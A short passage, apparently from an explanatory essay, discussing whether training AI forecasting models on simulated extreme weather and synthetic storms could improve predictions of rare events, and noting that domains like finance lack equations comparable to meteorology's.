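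It is still mostly unknown whether training on artificial extremes would improve AI forecasts. Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the remedies that remain largely untested. Sun and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to insert artificial storms into realistic global maps without causing unphysical predictions.

All these methods also require a model of what is possible. Meteorologists have the equations of motion, which apply to storms that have never happened, but there are no comparable equations for financial markets or for the objects that might appear on a road. Even in meteorology, someone has to choose what to look for. Lancelin and colleagues searched for heat waves, and Hakim and Agrawal could aim for a storm like Sandy because Sandy had already happened.
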